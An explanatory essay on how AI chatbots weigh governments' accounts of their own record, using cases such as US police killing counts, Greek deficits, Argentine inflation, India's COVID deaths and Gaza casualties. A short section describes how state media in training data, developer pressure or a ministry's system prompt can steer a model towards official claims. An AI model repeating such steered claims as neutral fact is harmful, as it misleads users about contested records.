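# How much AI systems should defer to governments' own accounts of their record

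## What a government's account of its record is, and where AI systems meet it

An official self-report is any statement in which a government, or a body it controls, describes its own conduct or results. Governments make such statements when they publish crime figures, keep registers of deaths and prisoners, answer accusations at press conferences, and write to United Nations committees about how they treat detainees. People have long read these statements in newspapers and yearbooks, and a growing number now get them from AI chatbots. The University of Oxford's 2026 Digital News Report, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%.

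When someone asks a chatbot about a government's record, the chatbot has to decide how to treat the official account, which is often only one of several. How much AI systems should defer to governments is therefore a practical question. Deference means believing a claim, or repeating it as fact, because of who made it and beyond what the other evidence supports.

### One question and four answers

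Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people the police killed in the United States in 2025. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has collected data on police use of force since 2019, but it publishes no total. Police agencies report voluntarily. According to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*, the agencies that reported for 2025 covered 78% of the country's law enforcement officers, and the FBI releases national counts only when coverage reaches at least 80%. The Washington Post, which had counted fatal police shootings for ten years, stopped at the start of 2025. Campaign Zero, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that campaigns against police violence, gives a figure of at least 1,314 deaths in Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026). A second tally under the Mapping Police Violence name, which a commercial site reprints on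 a page called *Police Violence*, puts the number at 1,202.

The chatbot would have more sources for 2015, when a newspaper, an NGO and a group of academics all produced totals it could compare with the government's.

| Who counted | Deaths in 2015 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 523 | Death certificates that mention the police |
| The Guardian | 1,086 | Local news reports |
| Mapping Police Violence (the tally with 1,202 for 2025) | 1,099 | Mainly news reports |
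| Academic estimate | 1,166 | Comparison of the government's list with the Guardian's |

The newspaper's staff arrived at its number by searching local coverage for deaths at the hands of police and asking local agencies for details that the coverage lacked. NGOs work in much the same way, but with more automation. Campaign Zero's software, for example, filtered over 300,000 news alerts in 2025, its researchers went through more than 100,000 of them, and every case passes two rounds of human review before publication. Academics mostly rely on others to collect cases, then compare the existing lists and estimate how many deaths all of them missed.

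The estimate of 1,166 comes from Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*. They removed from the Guardian's list the deaths that did not fit the official definition, then matched the rest against death records. They found 487 deaths on both lists, 599 on the Guardian's alone and 36 on the government's alone. The Guardian had therefore caught 487 of the 523 deaths on the government's list, or 93.1%. If it caught the same share of all deaths, its 1,086 deaths are 93.1% of a true total of about 1,166, and some 44 deaths were on neither list. (The published figure comes from a regression over three-month periods, but this simpler calculation for the whole year gives the same answer.) Statisticians call the method capture–recapture, after a way of estimating animal populations.

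The estimate of 1,166 deaths works only if whether a death is on one list has no bearing on its chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here, because reporters often learn of a death from a police press release, and coroners often learn the circumstances from a police report. A death that the police keep quiet about may therefore be missing from both lists, in which case the true total is higher than 1,166.

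The same doubt affects what counts as an independent source, meaning one that the government neither controls nor funds and that did not get its information from that government. The Guardian's count is clearly free of government control and funding, but some of its information came from the government.

Definitions can also make official figures misleading. The FBI's *Justifiable Homicide, 2015-2024* (2025) gives 1,936 killings by police over ten years, but this includes only lawful killings of people committing serious crimes, and only the cases that police agencies chose to report. The Washington Post counted at least 10,429 fatal police shootings in a decade, as Truthout reported. A chatbot that gave 1,936 as the number of people killed by police would be wrong, even though the figure comes from a genuine document.

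### Kinds of official self-report

Statistics are the most familiar kind of account. They are numbers a government gathers in order to publish, such as the FBI's use-of-force collection, unemployment rates and school results. They usually have a written method that outsiders can read and criticise.

An administrative register is a set of records that officials keep for some other purpose, such as death certificates, prison rolls or court files. Totals drawn from registers depend on whoever filled in each entry, though they look like any other statistic. In the American case, a coroner or medical examiner describes the death in words, a state registry forwards the text, and the National Center for Health Statistics converts it into codes, mostly by computer. If the description doesn't mention the police, neither staff nor software can detect their involvement at later stages. Feldman and colleagues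 trace most of the missing deaths to that omission, which need not be deliberate.

Denials and press statements concern particular events. A spokesperson often makes them within hours, when a lawsuit or a minister's job may be at stake, and they seldom come with a method to inspect. They therefore deserve separate treatment from statistics, even when the same ministry issues both. Officials also make statements against interest, which are more credible than self-serving claims because they harm the party making them. For example, the FBI has acknowledged in a paper on its own use-of-force data collection that some agencies send incomplete information and others send none.

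Reports to treaty bodies are longer and more lawyerly. A state that joins the UN Convention against Torture, for example, agrees to report to a committee of experts every four years on what it has done to comply. These reports tend to give more detail about laws and training courses than about how detainees were treated. NGOs often send the same committee a rival account.

State media are news outlets that a government owns, funds or directs editorially, and an outlet can have one of these ties without the others. The BBC World Service receives money from the British government but doesn't take editorial orders from it, while a privately owned Chinese news site may have to carry an official text word for word. When a government-controlled outlet reports on that government, its reporting is an official self-report in the form of journalism. When an outlet has government funding but real editorial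 freedom, its reporting on that government is neither an official self-report nor an independent source.

### Degrees of deference

A chatbot can handle the official figure for 2015 in at least four ways.

| Treatment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stating it as fact | "US police killed 523 people in 2015." |
| Attributing it | "US death certificates record 523 killings by police in 2015." |
| Weighing it | "US police killed about 1,170 people in 2015; the official count of 523 missed more than half, because many death certificates leave out the police." |
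| Leaving it out | "US police killed 1,086 people in 2015, according to the Guardian." |

Attribution means reporting a claim as someone's without vouching for it. Cautious writers usually rely on it, but it is less neutral than it looks. Somebody who reads only the attributed answer will probably remember 523, because the answer gives no other number. Leaving out the official figure is also a problem, because the reader never learns that the government's count is half the newspaper's, which is itself a fact about the government's record.

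Weighing is harder for the system, because it has to judge how strongly each source's statement counts as evidence. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if a thing happened divided by its probability if the thing did not happen. A ratio near one means the statement is hardly evidence. Weighing does not always produce a number. When readers asked the fact-checking site PolitiFact whether deaths at the hands of American police were rising, its writers answered "We don't know" after going through the available databases.

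If good evidence supports an official figure, stating it as fact is accurate and isn't deference in the sense used here. Wording that is too trusting for the number of police killings may be right for the number of registered births. A chatbot that added "the government claims" to both figures would mislead people about the births.

### Where an official claim enters an AI system

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. An official claim can enter the system, or change within it, at four points.

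In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and picks up facts and turns of phrase as it does so. What it learns depends largely on repetition. If thousands of pages carry the figure 523 and a few dozen carry the correction, the model will tend to learn 523, and it may not learn where the number came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that governments' control of the media already affects what models write, through the training data. Among other things, they measured pro-government valence, which is how favourable an answer is to a country's rulers or institutions. Brandon Stewart, one of the team, remarked in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that "large language models separate the message from the messenger",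 whereas a newspaper reader can see which paper published a story.

In post-training, the later stages of training, the developer shapes how the model answers. People or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better-rated ones. Post-training usually adds few facts about police killings, but it strongly affects whether the model states 523 without attribution, attributes it, or compares it with the Guardian's count. A government can also press the developer at this point for the answers it wants.

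The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer, or a company using the developer's model, places before the conversation. Users normally do not see it. An interior ministry that runs a chatbot on its website could use the system prompt, without retraining the model, to tell it to answer only from ministry pages. Every visitor would then get only the official count.

Retrieval means searching for documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to answer from. Campaign Zero's report dates from February 2026, so a model whose pretraining ended earlier can give the report's total for 2025 only through retrieval. The search determines which pages the model sees, and when those pages conflict, the source names on them can affect the answer. Source preference is how far naming a source shifts a model towards the answer that source gives. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested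 13 language models by giving them conflicting information under different source labels. Overall, source preference was stronger for governments than for newspapers, and stronger for newspapers than for individuals.

A wrong answer looks the same to the user wherever the error came from, but the fix depends on the source. A developer can change a system prompt in a minute and a search index in days. Removing a much-repeated figure from what a model learned in pretraining is slow and may not work.

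### Too much deference and too little

AI systems that defer too much to governments can spread a state's untruths, in a neutral voice, to people who cannot see where the claims came from. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021) describes a conflict of interest, because the state responsible for the violence is also responsible for reporting it. The study estimates that official death records missed 55.5% of American police killings between 1980 and 2018. The danger may grow if governments learn that chatbots will repeat what they publish. Waight and colleagues conclude that states now have a stronger incentive to use their control of the media to try to shape what models write.

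An AI system that defers too little to governments throws away the best data there is. Police killings are unusual in having rival counts, which a patient outsider can compile because each death tends to make the local news. Hardly anyone outside government can produce most national statistics, such as counts of births, tax receipts or school enrolments. The Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *Principles of Official Statistics* quotes the UN's principles for official statistics, which call such figures "an indispensable element in the information system of a society". The General Assembly endorsed those principles in 2014, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The claim is hard to dispute, though it deserves some discount because statisticians wrote it about their own work.

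Even for police killings, outside counts are not always more complete than the government's. Dirlam (2025), in *An Examination of Supplementary Homicide Reports and Fatal Encounters Data*, compared the FBI's homicide reports with Fatal Encounters, an NGO database, for 170 large cities. After removing the 29% of the NGO's cases that fell outside the FBI's definition, Dirlam had 259 killings for 2001 from the NGO and 276 from the FBI, although a third of the FBI's monthly reports were missing. For 2011, the NGO had 407 and the FBI 220. The NGO probably missed more of the earlier killings because it began collecting only in 2013 and old local news is harder to find online. A rule of always preferring one source would have failed in one of the two years, and the error would have been much larger if that source were the FBI.

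Only the government's figures exist for years before 2000, so there is no choice between official and independent counts. The choice may be narrowing again for recent years. Of the independent counts that Dirlam lists, only Mapping Police Violence is still running. The Guardian's project covered 2015 and 2016, Fatal Encounters has added nothing since 2021, and the Post has stopped its count.

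## How official statistics go wrong and how outsiders detect it

An official figure can be badly wrong without anyone having lied, as when a coroner forgets to mention police involvement on a death certificate. At the other extreme, a government can take over its statistics office and publish whatever number suits it. Convenient definitions, late publication and pressure on the people who do the counting fall between these extremes.

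The cause of a wrong figure matters when judging the next one. Better forms and training would fix a coroner's omissions, whereas a government that has made up one figure may well make up another. Outsiders rarely see the cause directly. They can often show that the official figure differs from another measure of the same thing, though that measure has weaknesses too.

### Weak collection

*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* estimates that American death records missed 55.5% of police killings between 1980 and 2018. The researchers trusted the Guardian's count most, but it covered only 2015 and 2016, so they needed a way to judge the death records in other years.

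Researchers estimated how many police killings official death records missed by linking lists that overlap, a technique called network meta-regression. Suppose the death records for 2008 hold 50 deaths for every 100 in the Fatal Encounters database, and that in 2015 Fatal Encounters holds 110 for every 100 on the Guardian's list, because it includes deaths for which the police may not be responsible. The 2008 death records would then hold 50% of 110, or 55, for every 100 that the Guardian would have found. The researchers made all such comparisons in one regression, let the rate differ by state and racial group, and divided the recorded deaths by that rate. For 2015, this turned 504 recorded deaths into an estimated 1,110.

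The method assumes that the Guardian found every killing. Feldman and colleagues estimated that it found about 93%, which is one reason their total for 2015 was higher. The early years are a bigger problem because the researchers set aside the outside data from before 2005 as incomplete. For 25 of the 39 years, they had only the death records, which they corrected using later lists. The estimate is much more reliable for recent years (the records missed 51.8% of killings in 2018) than for the 1980s. The published margin of error, less than one percentage point either way, is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in the early years.

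Official death records missed an estimated 83.7% of police killings in Oklahoma and 16.4% in Maryland. A gap that large suggests local habits more than a national policy of concealment. In small rural counties the coroner can be the sheriff or a mortician, and the death certificate has an open box for how the injury occurred, with no instruction to mention the police. But some of the omissions may not be innocent. Many coroners and medical examiners work for or within police departments. In a 2011 survey of medical examiners, 22% said an elected official or appointee had pressed them to change their finding on the cause or manner of a death, though the question was not specifically about police killings.

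### A convenient definition

When a state owns a railway that loses money, the losses count toward the government's budget deficit if statisticians class the railway as part of government, but not if they class it as a business. Under European Union rules, a state-owned company belonged to government if its sales covered less than half of its costs. Greece had classed several companies below that threshold, including its railways, as businesses.

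The Greek deficit for 2009 went through four versions in under two years.

| Version | Deficit as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Greek government's forecast, April 2009 | 3.7% |
| New Greek government, October 2009 | 12.5% |
| Eurostat, April 2010 | 13.6% |
| Eurostat, November 2010 | 15.4% |

Definitions explain only part of the revisions. The largest jump came mostly from tax revenue that never arrived and spending the forecast had left out, including unpaid hospital bills. The last revision added the state companies to the government accounts, after Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund statistician, took over a newly independent Greek statistics office in August 2010.

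Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, detected the misreporting in Greece's figures through an audit. Its staff went to Athens, examined the accounts behind the totals and asked why each item was recorded where it was. An audit can find problems that are invisible from outside, such as a misclassified railway, but auditors work largely from documents the government gives them. Eurostat had already found in 2004 that Greece had understated earlier deficits, but that did not prevent a second scandal five years later.

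The 15.4% figure was also an official self-report, because Georgiou's office produced it and Eurostat approved it. Anyone who decided after 2009 to disbelieve all Greek government statistics would have rejected the correction along with the error.

### Delay and non-publication

Sometimes an official figure is missing altogether. The United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a 43-day government shutdown stopped the household survey (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). It was the first such gap in the history of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The cause was public, and the missing month did not obviously help anyone. India's delay in publishing its death registrations for 2021 was more awkward, because those numbers bore directly on a dispute between its government and the World Health Organization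 (WHO).

The dispute was about how many people the COVID-19 pandemic had killed. Countries' own counts depend on who could get a test, what doctors could diagnose and how they filled in certificates, so Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated excess deaths instead. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count all deaths in the period, whatever the cause.
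2. Estimate from earlier years how many deaths there would have been without the pandemic.
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

Estimating excess deaths doesn't require deciding what any one person died of. The estimate therefore includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it is lower if lockdowns prevented road accidents. Countries reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021, while WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, according to *Attributed causes of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

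Excess mortality estimates are most reliable where officials register nearly every death. Suppose a state has 100,000 deaths a year and registers 80% of them. If it then registers 90% and mortality doesn't change, registered deaths rise from 80,000 to 90,000, and an analyst who ignores the change in registration will count 10,000 excess deaths that never happened. If a lockdown closes registry offices, the same method underestimates excess deaths. *Preliminary Analysis of Excess Mortality in India During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Leffler, Lykins and colleagues, 2022) found that several Indian regions reported fewer deaths than expected in 2020, and excluded one state because the state's data looked anomalous.

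The WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the 481,000 COVID-19 deaths that India had reported. The WHO had no national monthly death totals for the pandemic, so it used registrations from 17 states and territories, some of them obtained by journalists, and assumed that deaths in the rest of the country followed a similar pattern. Other studies of state registrations also found a large gap. *Estimates of pandemic excess mortality in India based on civil registration data* (Banaji and Gupta, 2022) used data from 12 states with about 60% of India's people and found 28% more deaths than expected between April 2020 and May 2021. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a global study, estimated that India had 152.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 18.3 reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000.

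India's health ministry rejected WHO's estimate in May 2022. It objected that WHO had used a mathematical model when authentic registration data existed, and had relied on partial state figures from websites and press reports. Two days before WHO published, India had released its registrations for 2020, which showed only a modest rise. It did not release the registrations for 2021, the year of its worst wave, until May 2025.

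| Year | Deaths registered in India |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.6 million |
| 2020 | 8.1 million |
| 2021 | 10.2 million |

India registered about 3.1 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than it would have in two years like 2019. That is more than six times the reported number of COVID-19 deaths. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because the population was ageing and registration had been improving, but the table also leaves out unregistered deaths. *Large and unequal life expectancy declines during the COVID-19 pandemic in India* used a national household survey instead of death registrations. In the usable part of the sample, mortality was 17.1% higher in the pandemic months of 2020 than in 2019. If the rest of India was similar, there were 1.19 million excess deaths in 2020, 1.5 times WHO's estimate for that year and more than twice the rise in registrations.

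The late registrations support WHO's main finding, that India's count missed most of the deaths, but they don't confirm the figure of 4.7 million. Estimates for India's first two waves run from about 3.2 to 6.5 million. The ministry's complaint about modelling was fair, but its own government was best placed to make the model unnecessary. The evidence against the national count came largely from Indian state governments, whose registrars kept recording deaths throughout the pandemic.

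### Pressure on staff

The Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census after it gave unsatisfactory results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*. Pressure in democracies is milder and doesn't always produce a false figure.

Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou with deliberately inflating the 2009 deficit, although Eurostat had accepted his numbers without reservation. Judges dismissed the charge more than once, but prosecutors revived it. In 2017 an appeal court convicted him of a lesser offence, sending the figures to Eurostat without a prior vote by his agency's board, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European code of practice for statistics gives such decisions to the head of the statistics office alone. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him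 a fair trial. The figures stood, but any Greek statistician could see that correcting the record had led to his prosecution and conviction.

President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on 1 August 2025. That morning the bureau had reported weak job growth for July and made large downward revisions to the two months before. Trump called the numbers "RIGGED" and accused McEntarfer of having faked earlier ones to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that his administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. Groshen ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017 and so is not a neutral party, but nobody else has presented such evidence either. Trump did cite an overstatement of 818,000 jobs as of March 2024. However, the bureau had announced that correction itself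 in August 2024, over two months before the election, which would make little sense if it were faking numbers to help the governing party.

Revisions of this kind are routine. The monthly jobs figure comes from a survey of employers, some of whom reply late, so the bureau updates each month's figure twice as more answers come in. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports an average change of 53,000 jobs, up or down, between the first and third versions in 2025. Once a year, the bureau also compares the survey with unemployment-insurance tax records, which nearly all employers must file with state agencies. This comparison is more useful than the monthly updates for detecting manipulation, because anyone inflating the survey would also have to alter records that come from employers and state officials to avoid detection.

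The bureau's critics had a real error to point to. The final check for March 2025 cut the number of jobs by 862,000, or 0.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Revisions over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2%, and the largest was 0.3%. The survey was overstating employment before Trump dismissed anyone, but the bureau found the error through its usual procedure and published it.

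Since August 2025, the more pressing question has been whether the bureau shades its figures to please the president, and the evidence up to December 2026 suggests it does not. When the Senate confirmed the career economist Brett Matsumoto as the bureau's new head in August 2026, Mutikani reported no sign of manipulation and noted that the bureau had continued to announce job losses and higher inflation. The jobs report released a few hours before the vote contained the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. In December, the bureau reported a loss of 6,000 jobs for November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revised the previous two months down by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

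Unwelcome figures are reassuring but may still be wrong, since a bureau could report a loss of 6,000 jobs when the true loss was 60,000. Comparing the survey with tax records is a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the survey's overstatement for March 2026 at only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. The survey's total for that month includes eight months of figures from after the dismissal, so inflating them by tens of thousands of jobs a month would have left a much larger gap. However, the bureau compiles both sides of the comparison, the March 2026 result is preliminary, and no tax-record check yet covers later months.

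Private figures provide a rougher check on those later months. A day before the official release, EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026) reported that estimate from Revelio Labs, a data company. The bureau's figure was about 44,000 lower. That gap is smaller than an ordinary revision, and a bureau trying to flatter the government would have reported a higher figure. Econbrowser also found job growth slowing in both the bureau's series and the one from ADP, a payroll company. However, such companies have data on only part of the labour market, and ADP adjusts its estimates to fit official employment data, so their agreement with the bureau is weaker evidence than it looks.

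At present, weak data collection is a better-documented threat to American statistics than political interference. More than a third of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and a shortage of resources had led it to collect fewer consumer prices and drop about 350 producer price indexes. Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau, told Lucia Mutikani of Reuters that she also feared the administration might apply to statisticians a new rule that strips job protection from federal staff who work on policy. Applying the rule to them would make the next dismissal easier and much less visible.

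### Invention

Consumer price indexes depend on a sample of shops, and statisticians keep the list confidential because anyone who has it can pressure those shops to hold prices down. In *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, Cavallo (2021) reports that Argentina's government tried to identify the sampled retailers before it took over the national statistics institute. After the takeover in January 2007, official inflation stayed low while Argentines saw prices in the shops rise.

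Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, built a rival index from supermarket websites. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, sets out how it worked:

1. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket and recorded the price of every product.
2. For each product, Cavallo divided the day's price by the previous day's. Within a category such as milk, he took the geometric mean of these ratios (multiply n ratios together and take the nth root). If one carton goes up by 10% and another stays the same, the category rises by the square root of 1.10 × 1.00, or about 4.9%.
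3. He multiplied each category's daily changes together to get its price level over time.
4. He averaged the categories, giving each the weight that it had in the official index.

The online index showed average inflation of 20.14% a year. The official index for the same kinds of goods showed 8.38%.

Cavallo's best evidence that a supermarket's website can be a good guide to inflation is that the same method came close to the official figures in four other countries. It gave 3.00% in Chile against an official 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela against 29.38%. The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia. Argentina was the only country where the two differed widely. The gap there remained large when Cavallo instead used a second supermarket, an index made up only of goods under price controls, or a basket of 45 basic foods matched to the government's own.

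Cavallo's method has limits. It relied on one retailer in one city, and a single retailer can raise its prices earlier or later than the rest, which is why the match with official figures in the other countries was weaker from month to month than from year to year. The goods he tracked made up just under half of Argentina's official basket. Rents, bus fares and most other services were missing, so the index could not measure total inflation. It also used the government's weights, which was safe only because the government was falsifying the prices and had left the weights usable.

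The official series looks more like real data scaled down than invented numbers. It rose and fell at much the same times as the online series, and both slowed in the recession of 2009. Cavallo found that the best way to reproduce the official rate was to take a third of the online rate. A test for suspiciously smooth or random-looking figures might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Argentina's false price index also distorted other statistics that used it. When online prices replace the official ones, the share of Argentines in poverty in early 2011 rises from 9.9% to 25.9%. Economic growth falls from the reported 10% to 0.5%, because statisticians subtract inflation from the growth in spending to find the growth in real output. The 0.5% figure is probably too low because it applies supermarket prices to the whole economy, but growth was still lower than the government reported.

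In 2011 Argentina's government began fining local economists who collected prices independently and pressing them to stop. Cavallo's software could run from abroad, so it kept collecting prices. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) reports that the manipulation ended in December 2015, after voters had elected a new government. As in India, some of the better numbers came from other officials in the same country. The paper mentions that some of Argentina's provincial governments had published inflation estimates in line with the online figures.

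### Reported growth and night-time lights

Cavallo's method depends on shops posting their prices. Economic output can't be observed as directly, so researchers have used satellites to measure light at night. Streets, factories and houses usually give off more light as an economy grows, and a finance ministry can't easily fake that light.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the light from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with the gross domestic product (GDP) that their governments reported. He estimated an elasticity, which is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%, and allowed it to vary with how free each country was on the scale of Freedom House, an American NGO. In simplified form:

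growth in reported GDP = (b + c × lack of freedom) × growth in light

If governments of all kinds report equally honestly, and light follows true output in the same way everywhere, c should be zero. Martinez found it was positive. If a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in a democracy's reported GDP, the same increase goes with about 4% growth in an autocracy's. He concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by roughly 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 22% over ten years would appear to have grown by 31%.

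Even with honest statistics, autocracies' GDP could grow faster than their night lights if their growth came from industries that need little lighting. Martinez controlled for economic structure, level of development and other differences, and the gap remained. He also found a larger gap where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so, which real differences in lighting wouldn't easily explain. But he could control only for differences he could measure. Satellites also record light less accurately in some countries than in others, and Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022) had to account for this in their own estimates in *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*.

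The comparison can't show that democracies report honestly, because it measures only how much more autocracies overstate growth than democracies do. Chan, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, and co-authors used night-time lights to look for exaggeration in democracies. They found that when reported growth was about 1% above the growth estimated from the lights, support for the governing party later rose by about 0.5%. They interpret this as governments gaining support by manipulating the figures. But the lights may also miss some real growth, in office work for instance, and voters may reward governments for it.

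Martinez's estimate that autocracies overstate growth by 35% is an average across many countries and two decades. Some autocracies in his data may have reported accurately, and others may have exaggerated far more. Cutting a particular autocracy's growth figure by about a quarter to undo a 35% overstatement would treat the average as a fact about that country. Night-time lights data can justify a closer look at the country's accounts, but it isn't enough to determine the correct figure.

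## Killings, detention and abuse as told by states, NGOs, journalists and academics

What happened in a prison or a bombed house is much harder to check than Argentina's inflation rate, which anyone with a computer could compare with the prices on a supermarket's website. A government accused of killing or torturing people often controls the site, the records and many of the witnesses, who may be its own soldiers or prisoners. Its refusal to open a file doesn't prove the accusation, because it may have a legitimate reason to keep the file closed, such as protecting an informant (courts have their own rules for evidence that a party withholds).

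Accusations of this kind also contain several claims. When a bomb hits a house, people can disagree about how many died, whose bomb it was and whether the dead were civilians, and a government may be right about one of these and wrong about another. Even a false denial may be honest, because a defence minister relies on reports from the units under suspicion.

### How each source gets its information

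The state usually has the best information. Its air force keeps flight logs and video, and its prisons keep registers and medical files. But video from an aircraft doesn't show who is inside a building, and guards who beat a prisoner to death have little reason to record it. Admitting abuse can lose a government money and allies and send officials to prison, so governments are usually tempted to understate it. They are tempted to overstate how many enemy fighters they have killed and how much harm others have done to their own people.

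Human rights NGOs rely mainly on survivors and relatives, whom they often interview by phone or after they have left the country. They also use satellite images, leaked files and local social media posts. They miss cases where nobody survived or where people are too frightened to talk, and the people who manage to leave may not be typical of those who stayed. Shocking findings bring an NGO the attention and donations it needs, but false ones would damage its reputation. An NGO that works inside a country may also soften its criticism to keep its access.

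Journalists can reach a site within hours and sometimes obtain documents that no NGO has. They also move on quickly, and competition to publish first tempts them to report a spokesperson's claim before anyone can check it. Their access depends on whoever controls the territory. After war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, Israel barred foreign reporters from entering on their own, which left most of the work to local journalists. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* counts 11 deaths among about 1,600 active journalists in the war's first week, nearly seven times the rate for adults in general. With so few deaths, the true ratio could be anywhere from about four to twelve, but even a fourfold risk seriously hinders reporting.

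Academics seldom see the events themselves. Their surveys and statistical models make them better at estimating totals than at establishing who fired a particular shell. They are also slow. Researchers finished interviewing households in Gaza in January 2025, and a journal published their results in February 2026. Striking results are easier to publish than dull ones, and some academics have political sympathies. Peer reviewers can check the calculations but can't repeat the interviews.

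### Civilian deaths in the war against ISIS

A US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria in 2014. By March 2022 it had acknowledged killing 1,437 civilians. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that Airwars, a British NGO that tracks civilian harm from military action, put the number between 8,192 and 13,243. The lower estimate is nearly six times the coalition's count.

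The coalition reviewed reports of deaths one at a time and counted only those it judged credible. The US military's Central Command (CENTCOM) published results for June 2018 that covered 125 completed reviews. Reviewers accepted 16 reports, involving 105 deaths, set aside 3 as duplicates and judged the other 106 not credible. That label also covered reports with too little detail to match to a strike, so it didn't mean that nobody had died. Reviewers rarely visited the site or spoke to survivors.

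Airwars starts from local news and social media, much of it in Arabic. Its *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* currently estimates 8,264 to 13,360 deaths from declared or likely coalition actions. Airwars includes an incident on the strength of local reporting only if it rates at least "fair", the grade given when two or more credible sources report the harm and a military was probably or certainly active nearby. Two posts may repeat one rumour, however, and in Mosul and Raqqa, where several forces were firing into the same streets, Airwars may blame the coalition for someone else's shell. It will also miss deaths that nobody posted about.

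The coalition said in its defence that it judged each report on the information available to it, much of which outsiders lacked, and that it was willing to reopen old cases. Visits to the sites are a better test than either side's desk work. In the New York Times Magazine in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal described visits to nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. In the areas they examined systematically, about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Findings from a few districts around Mosul can't yield a total for two countries, but they are very hard to reconcile with the figure of 1,437.

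The 1,437 deaths are hardly in doubt, because admitting them harmed the coalition. The US military later gave Airwars the coordinates of 341 incidents that account for roughly 1,400 of them, according to Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL*. Airwars has assessed 2,984 alleged incidents in all. Many may be unfounded, but the coalition's total is best treated as a minimum, and the coalition itself wrote "at least" before the number in its statement for June 2018. Britain, which flew in the same campaign for eight years, accepts having killed one civilian. Airwars announced in 2023 that it would go to a tribunal because the defence ministry had refused to release basic information about that case.

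### Gaza's death toll

Gaza's health ministry is part of the Hamas-run government, and Hamas has an obvious interest in a high count of deaths from Israeli attacks. Israel has repeatedly said that the ministry's figures are unreliable and count civilians and fighters together. Others suspect the ministry counts too few deaths, because bodies lie under rubble and hospitals have stopped working. Two research teams have estimated violent deaths using different methods, and both found that the ministry had undercounted them.

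| Period from 7 October 2023 | Ministry's count | Estimate | Share missed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 41% | Capture–recapture |
| To 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 35% | Household survey |

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues published the earlier estimate in the Lancet in January 2025. They used capture–recapture, the method that Feldman and colleagues applied to American police killings, but with three lists instead of two: hospital morgue records, an online form on which relatives could report deaths to the ministry, and obituaries on social media. Each death belongs to one of eight groups, depending on which lists it appears on. Researchers can count seven and must estimate the eighth, the deaths on no list. The third list lets them allow for some dependence between the others, such as a family not filling in the form because the hospital has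 already recorded the death. The estimate is still too low if some people, such as whole families buried together, were unlikely to appear on any list.

Two of those lists came from the ministry, so the estimate wasn't fully independent of it, but the household survey was. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,000 households in 200 locations chosen to represent Gaza's population. Interviewers asked who had belonged to the household on the eve of the war and what had happened to each person. The answers covered 9,729 people, according to The New Arab's *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll above 75,000 in first 16 months*. The estimate of 75,200 deaths is about 3.4% of Gaza's population, equivalent to some 330 deaths among the people covered. With so few deaths in a sample, chance can noticeably shift the estimate,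 and the published range runs from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure of 49,090 is well below that range.

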